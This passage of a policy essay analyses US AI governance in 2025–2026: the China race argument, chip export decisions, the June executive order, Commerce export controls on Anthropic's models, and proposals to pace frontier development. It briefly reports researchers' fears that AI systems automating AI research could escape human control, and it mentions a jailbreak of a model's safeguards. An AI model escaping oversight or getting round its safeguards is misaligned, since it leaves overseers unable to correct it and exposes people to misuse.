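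Hawley and Blumenthal came closest to proposing a power to block releases when they introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the Senate on September 29, 2025. The bill would require the Energy Department to evaluate models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the level at which Biden's order had required reports. Developers would have to join the program and give the department whatever it requested, which could include code, training data and weights. Nobody could release a covered model without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Hawley's office cited national security as a reason for the bill, along with civil liberties and labor protections.

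The bill is not quite a licensing regime, because it sets no test that a model must pass. A developer that cooperated fully could release a model even if its test results were alarming. But the bill sets no deadline for the department's requests, so officials might be able to delay a release by making more of them. The bill also orders the department to send Congress a plan within 360 days that recommends licensing requirements and other rules. The department could end up holding the weights of every frontier model, which would make it an attractive target for the theft that Anthropic and the safety groups feared.

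That December, Dorsey (2025), writing at the Heritage Foundation, made a conservative version of the reply, about preemption instead of licensing. *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* argued that China can order people to use AI, while the United States has to persuade them. Dorsey cited surveys in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI products did more good than harm, and in which 81 percent of respondents said they would trust AI more if laws governed its use. Dorsey concluded that Congress should pass federal standards first and preempt state laws afterward. The surveys give this argument limited support, because what people say would make them trust a product is a poor guide to what they will use, and because the Chinese figure measures opinion, which the government cannot simply order.

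### The dispute over selling chips to China

Critics accused the administration of inconsistency. They said it had cited the race with China when it opposed state AI laws, and then let Nvidia sell China the compute needed to catch up.

In April 2025 the administration restricted the H20, as Anthropic and the institute had asked. It reversed the decision in July, and in August agreed to license the sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue. On December 8 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the government. Six days earlier Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, had urged a Senate subcommittee to resist such sales. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) called chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor in whether China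 closes the gap. He estimated that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, with output perhaps a hundred times greater.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered that the controls had mostly helped Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, and that the United States gained when the world's developers, including China's, built on American chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was blunter in July 2025, saying that if the United States sold China chips a few steps behind the best, Chinese developers would become addicted to American technology. The December decision still excluded Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation. Chhabra responded to the addiction argument that Beijing would tolerate other countries' dependence on China but not China's dependence on them. Events partly support his view, since Chinese officials discouraged companies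 from buying the H20 and at first held up imports of the H200.

Nvidia's argument is stronger over a decade than over a year or two. Huawei still makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, so for now American chips would mostly add to China's supply instead of displacing Chinese ones. The administration's two positions are consistent if winning means supplying the technology that most of the world uses, as Smith of Microsoft had told Cruz's committee, but they are hard to reconcile if it means having the best model first. Anyone who thinks a few weeks' review of an American model would endanger the country needs to explain why selling chips that speed up Chinese developers would not.

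Members of both parties tried to limit the president's discretion. In October 2025 the Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the annual defense bill. The act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers first, but the final defense bill left it out. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block chip sales to China much as it can block arms sales. The same month, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to chips that foreign customers rent over the internet. Americans for Responsible Innovation had supported an earlier version of that bill. Any of these bills not enacted by early January 2027 will expire with the current Congress.

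### Whether a lead lasts

Abiri argues that a lead in AI does not last long enough to justify giving up safeguards for it. Methods spread through open-weight models, published research and people who change jobs, and the cost of matching an older model falls quickly.

Epoch AI, a research group, calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. The best Chinese models were still some months behind in December 2026. These comparisons cover only released models, so they leave out the stronger ones that American companies have not released.

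The gap in compute is much wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares only two sites, but it fits a forecast in Amodei's early 2025 essay. He guessed that the major American companies had only two or three times as many chips as DeepSeek, and expected the difference to grow greatly. It apparently has, without an equally large change in how far Chinese models lag behind American ones.

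Distillation may explain part of this. Chhabra told the senators that Chinese laboratories used it to make up for their shortage of compute, and in September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing it on an industrial scale. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026).

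If the official is even partly right, the race argument is weaker, because Chinese companies can distill an American model only once they have access to it, and an earlier release gives them that access sooner. Tighter security and checks on customers would then protect the American lead more directly than lighter regulation. But a short lead doesn't prove Abiri right, because a slow enough rule could use up all of it.

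### How much speed a rule costs

Abiri argues that well-designed rules slow innovation little and sometimes speed it up. Much of the evidence comes from other industries. A British program that let financial firms test products under supervision cut the time to approval by 40 percent. The FDA's median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress authorized user fees and later reforms. Abiri includes one survey among early data on AI rules, but its questions to investors were about digital assets. The drug figures suggest that money and deadlines can make a regulator faster, but a ten-month review would still be longer than the average Chinese lag. Abiri concedes that bad rules do harm and gives the Dodd-Frank banking law as an example.

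How much a review would shrink the American lead depends heavily on what the developer may do while waiting. Suppose the lead is seven months, Chinese developers keep their pace, and each new frontier model waits 30 days for a government review. If the company can keep using the model internally and training its successor, only the release date moves. The lead in released models falls to about six months and stays there, because every later model also comes out a month late. If the company has to stop work on the next model until the review ends, each review takes about another month off the lead.

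| Models reviewed | Lead left if only release waits | Lead left if development also stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 3 | 6 months | 4 months |
| 7 | 6 months | None |

Under the stricter design, a company that produced three frontier models a year would lose the whole lead in a little over two years. A four-month lead would be gone after four models. A single 30-day halt would shorten either lead by one month.

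These figures probably overstate the loss. Researchers would rarely stop all work while one model was under review, and if Chinese companies learn partly from American releases, delaying those releases would slow them too. The example leaves out customers who might choose a Chinese product during the delay, though a month seems a short time for many to switch.

### China's own rules

The race argument also depends on the assumption that Chinese developers face no similar delay, as Sacks had claimed when he defended the repeal of Biden's order. But China adopted binding rules on generative AI in July 2023, three months before Biden signed that order. An earlier draft of the rules contained a blanket requirement for prior licensing. According to Abiri, the final rules dropped that requirement and an unrealistic demand for accuracy, but kept algorithm filings, security assessments and a duty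 to respect "core socialist values."

For a chatbot open to the Chinese public, the filing can work much like a permit. Abiri, citing the Cambridge AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, reports that Baidu waited about six months for ERNIE Bot's security assessment. Later models often passed in weeks once companies knew what paperwork to submit, and 346 services had registered by March 2025.

The rules apply to services for the public and deal largely with political content, so they are weak evidence of how much an American safety license would burden companies. Still, Chinese companies narrowed the gap while having to pass a government check before launch. The history of the rules also gives the race argument some support, since scholars Abiri cites think competition with the United States helped persuade Beijing to relax the draft.

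### Whether arriving first brings security

Abiri expects haste to do more damage than even a lasting lead would prevent, in which case the lead would not justify it. A developer that skips safeguards may help terrorists with biological weapons and give foreign propagandists cheap tools, and rival states will have the same capabilities months later anyway. This argument is persuasive for American models, but domestic oversight does not reach Chinese models such as R1.

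Hendrycks and colleagues worry that if a country came close to building superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), alarmed rivals could sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, at worst, missiles. They also think that if people let AI systems take over AI research at full speed, they will probably lose control of those systems. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a more than 10 percent chance of losing control.

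In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that there is little evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence, and that Americans who act as if it is could start the race they fear. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

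The best answer to Ó hÉigeartaigh holds even if China is not racing now. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) presents it as the reasoning behind one of the doctrines it surveys. Once AI systems can do most AI research, the country with the best systems improves them fastest, so its lead grows. A gap of a few months could become permanent and yield weapons that neutralize a rival's defenses. China could benefit from this without having planned on it. The paper quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh as granting that such a turning point is plausible. If it is near, the average lag since 2023 is a poor guide, and one month could matter a great deal.

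Anyone who relies on that answer has to accept that the systems which would make a small lead decisive are the same ones Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to lose control of. Testing a model would be most valuable before a company uses it to build the next one, but delays from reviews at that point would add up.

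## Government control over model releases and the renewed dispute, 2026

In 2026 the federal government began deciding when some American frontier models could be released to the public. Congress had not passed a law giving it that power, and Trump had revoked Biden's much milder reporting order the year before. The change started in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and the White House began planning how to examine such models before release.

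### The June executive order

Trump nearly abandoned the plan in late May, when the White House invited leading AI executives to a signing and then abruptly postponed it (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). He worried that the policy could dull America's technological edge, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). That concern is close to the race argument, but it delayed the order by less than two weeks. The text barely changed, although the final order gave the government up to 30 days with a model, down from 90 in the May draft. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), which reported all three figures.

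Trump signed the order on June 2 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models," based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers that join a voluntary framework let the government use such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other "trusted partners," whom they choose together with the government. The order does not limit the time between sharing the model with those partners and releasing it to the public.

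The order then includes a disclaimer that nothing "in this section" authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A later clause preserves any powers agencies already have under other laws. The order doesn't name China, but it mentions protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries.

Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, praised the disclaimer. But in the institute's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, he also saw hints of a growing government role in identifying frontier models and picking partners. The legal journal Just Security pointed out that Trump had given up little, since a president needs a new or existing law to create a licensing regime and the order invoked none. The Commerce Department invoked an existing law ten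 days later.

### How the Commerce Department stopped two models

Anthropic launched Fable 5, a version of its Mythos technology for general use, on June 9. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic would need a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

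The department used an "is-informed" letter. Export controls normally apply to publicly listed categories of goods and technology, but officials can use an is-informed letter to require one company to get a license for a particular item, starting when the letter arrives. Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a license where an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. American export law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the letter covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

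The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to apply these controls both to AI models and to merely providing access to them. Biden's diffusion rule would have restricted exports of the most powerful unpublished model weights, but the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

The export rule allowed Americans to keep using the two models, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic shut them off for every customer to be sure of complying. The Council on Foreign Relations thought it would have been nearly impossible to quickly separate citizens from foreigners among the users of such a widely distributed product.

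Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, reported that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. The accounts could both be accurate if he named the users he was worried about but didn't explain why these models posed the danger. The restrictions applied worldwide, including to customers in allied countries, which went well beyond the stated fear, although a customer anywhere might pass access along.

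The reason for the letter is less clear. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, mentions a disagreement over a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, that adversaries might have exploited. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, some people blamed Anthropic's decision to share a powerful version of its model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. The public record doesn't show whether China was the main worry or mostly a usable legal basis for the letter.

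The department first let Anthropic release the models to specific trusted partners. On June 30, 18 days after imposing the license requirement, Lutnick lifted it altogether (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The models returned on July 1.

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. At the government's request, it released the model that day only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news." OpenAI also objected to making such limits the default, according to the intelligence firm Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). No known order compelled the company to agree. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

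### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, of the liberal Center for American Progress, thinks these events created de facto licensing, in which the government controls releases without a licensing statute. In *The Many Open Questions*, written for the legal site Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) stressed how little anyone outside the government and the leading companies knew about the rules. The administration had finished the voluntary framework in August but had not published it, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether a developer that joined could still share models with foreign governments.

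In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that the administration's steps together created a licensing regime, though no single step did. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, he argues, so it could hardly treat a government request as optional. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, contains a similar judgment by a writer who had predicted this outcome when Trump signed the order.

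Conner overstates the legal conflict in calling the June 12 letter a "stark contradiction" of the order's disclaimer. The disclaimer limits only what the section on frontier models authorizes, and Lutnick relied on export law, which the order expressly left alone. But because the disclaimer is worded so narrowly, it offers developers almost no protection. An official who wants to stop a release can look for authority elsewhere, as Lutnick did.

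There is a strong case for describing what happened in June and July as "licensing". Anthropic needed an actual license, and OpenAI waited for approval it had no evident legal duty to get. The case for calling it a "system" is weaker, because both episodes came before the framework existed and nobody has shown that Anthropic had refused an official request. Later reviews may have been more voluntary, but that is hard to judge without the framework's text. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

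Secrecy also favors the companies that have seen the rules. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview and that a coalition of left and right wanted the framework published. Conner also worries about political abuse, such as an administration giving one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and refusing the other's. The conservative group Americans for Prosperity had a similar fear in 2023, that officials would use licenses to favor their friends.

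### Critics of the controls who pointed to China

Analysts now applied the race argument to the controls. Stratfor warned that limits on releases and exports could give Chinese companies a victory, especially in foreign sales. An article in Lawfare predicted that foreign users who could no longer count on American models would turn to Chinese open-weight ones, and noted that Singapore's national model already builds on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

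The delays, eighteen days for Anthropic and twelve for OpenAI, were short compared with a Chinese lag that has averaged about seven months. The ban on foreign employees was potentially more serious, because it could have slowed work on the next model as well as sales of the current one. According to the Lawfare article, it barred most engineers at American laboratories from using their own best models, since up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born. But many foreign-born engineers are American citizens, so the share barred was probably lower.

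Unpredictability may do more harm than the lost days. A foreign bank or ministry that builds its software on an American model needs to know that the model will still be available next month. An article in War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, argued that every unpredictable pause pushes customers toward Chinese products, and that the United States therefore needs the kind of oversight body the June order disclaimed. This argument uses competition with China to support oversight rather than oppose it, and it seems right that American companies would lose fewer customers with published criteria and deadlines than with sudden letters. Some people in the industry had come to a similar view, and PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) found them yearning for Biden-style regulation.

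### What Amodei proposed

In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei welcomed the new order as a small step and asked for a law letting the government block model releases. In 2025 Anthropic had wanted mandatory testing only if evidence of serious risks emerged. Amodei argues that Mythos provided that evidence. He bases his proposal on the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Outside experts would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release if it found the risk unacceptable.

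This would be much closer to licensing than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025, under which a developer could release a model despite alarming results. Amodei would limit the power to the four dangers and add protections against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. The June 12 letter came with no public assessment.

He discusses China later in the essay, not in his argument for testing. There he compares a country facing a rival three years ahead in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He wants a coalition of democracies to share chips among themselves, deny them to adversaries and coordinate safety rules. He credits export controls with much of the American lead, but doesn't estimate how much of that lead the United States might lose by blocking a release.

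In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slowing the rate at which companies improve their models. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside laboratories and having democratic governments and industry govern the pace together. He had earlier argued for outcompeting China, but now also proposed seeking safety coordination with it while keeping the export controls.

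*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) outlined legislation that would include risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei still rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." He evidently thinks rivalry with China justifies continuing development, but not going as fast as possible.

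The race argument is strongest against the speed limit, under which a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for its own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the 60-day version through a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project and found that it delayed superintelligence by about four months. The delay was limited because researchers kept working with the previous model, which was only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock point out that this falls well short of the extra year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. For someone worried about China, four months may be too much, since it would use up more than half of a seven-month lead if Chinese developers kept their pace. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which would delay superintelligence by 37 days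 according to the same forecasting model.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks Amodei needs China's cooperation more than he admits. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have American companies resume research but proceed as slowly as they could without losing. He therefore sees the short American lead as a reason to negotiate, while opponents of regulation use it to argue for faster development.

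### Trump, Sacks and Huang

Trump replied to the September essay on September 13, saying that "whoever wins AI wins." The remark reduces the race argument to a claim about AI's importance and leaves out the effect of rules. Yet three months earlier, he had let his Commerce Department withdraw two leading American models.

On September 29, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among its terms. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as pressing ahead while companies police themselves. But the White House was also considering making the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

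During Xi Jinping's visit in September, the administration agreed to a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei applauded the decision. Days later, Trump turned down broader cooperation, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

Sacks rarely relied on the race with China when he attacked an approval regime. He argued that it would encourage a cartel among the leading laboratories and let them capture their regulator, and he raised problems of product liability. Axios reported in December that he had called the November plan "regulatory capture." He had cited China when he defended the repeal of Biden's order in January 2025, but his main objections in 2026 did not depend on Chinese competition. The cartel objection deserves an answer, since antitrust law usually forbids competitors from agreeing to slow down together. Public rules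 made by Congress would address it better than a private agreement.

Huang's view of China differs from that of most people who use the race argument. He told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China was going to win the AI race, and complained about Western cynicism and the prospect of 50 sets of state rules. He soon softened this, saying China was "nanoseconds behind." He has also praised Chinese open-weight models, and on a visit to Beijing in July 2025 he called China's open-source AI a catalyst for global progress. As in the dispute over chip sales, Huang cares most that the world's developers build on American technology. Nvidia profits when they do, whichever country's models they run. This is an argument against rules that make American products less available abroad, but a weak argument against testing that ends before a product goes on sale.

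### The new coalitions

Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably to Amodei's September proposal. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed it. This was another change of position for Altman, who had asked for a licensing agency in 2023 and called prior approval disastrous in 2025. But supporting a slowdown in general doesn't commit any of them to Amodei's draft law. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November plan was poorly received outside Anthropic.

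Opponents now use a mix of arguments, several of which also appeal to people who want strict regulation. Karpf favors regulation but asks why Amodei should design it when Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. The conservative AEI published a warning that licensing would shut out newcomers and repeat Europe's mistakes. The James Madison Institute, a free-market group in Florida, raised an objection that doesn't depend on how far the United States is ahead of China. It warned that a president who vetted models could gain leverage similar to that of the Chinese government, which decides which AI products people may use and what those products may say.

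### Congress after the elections

Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and will then be able to hold hearings and issue subpoenas about the unpublished framework without Trump's consent. By late summer, several senators had written to the administration asking for information, and Conner urged the next Congress to investigate if the current one would not.

A licensing law would be much harder to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need Republican support, and Trump could veto whatever passed. Democrats also have reason to hesitate before giving this administration a formal power to block models. Conner proposes a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. He names the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts at parts of this. Both bills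 will expire with the current Congress unless it passes them.

Audits and incident reporting have better prospects than permits. The FRONTIER Act includes both and has bipartisan sponsors, and the companies that signed the September accord have accepted audits in principle. The dispute over preemption could still block such a bill. If it does, the Commerce Department will keep the export powers it used on June 12 and could send another company the same kind of letter.
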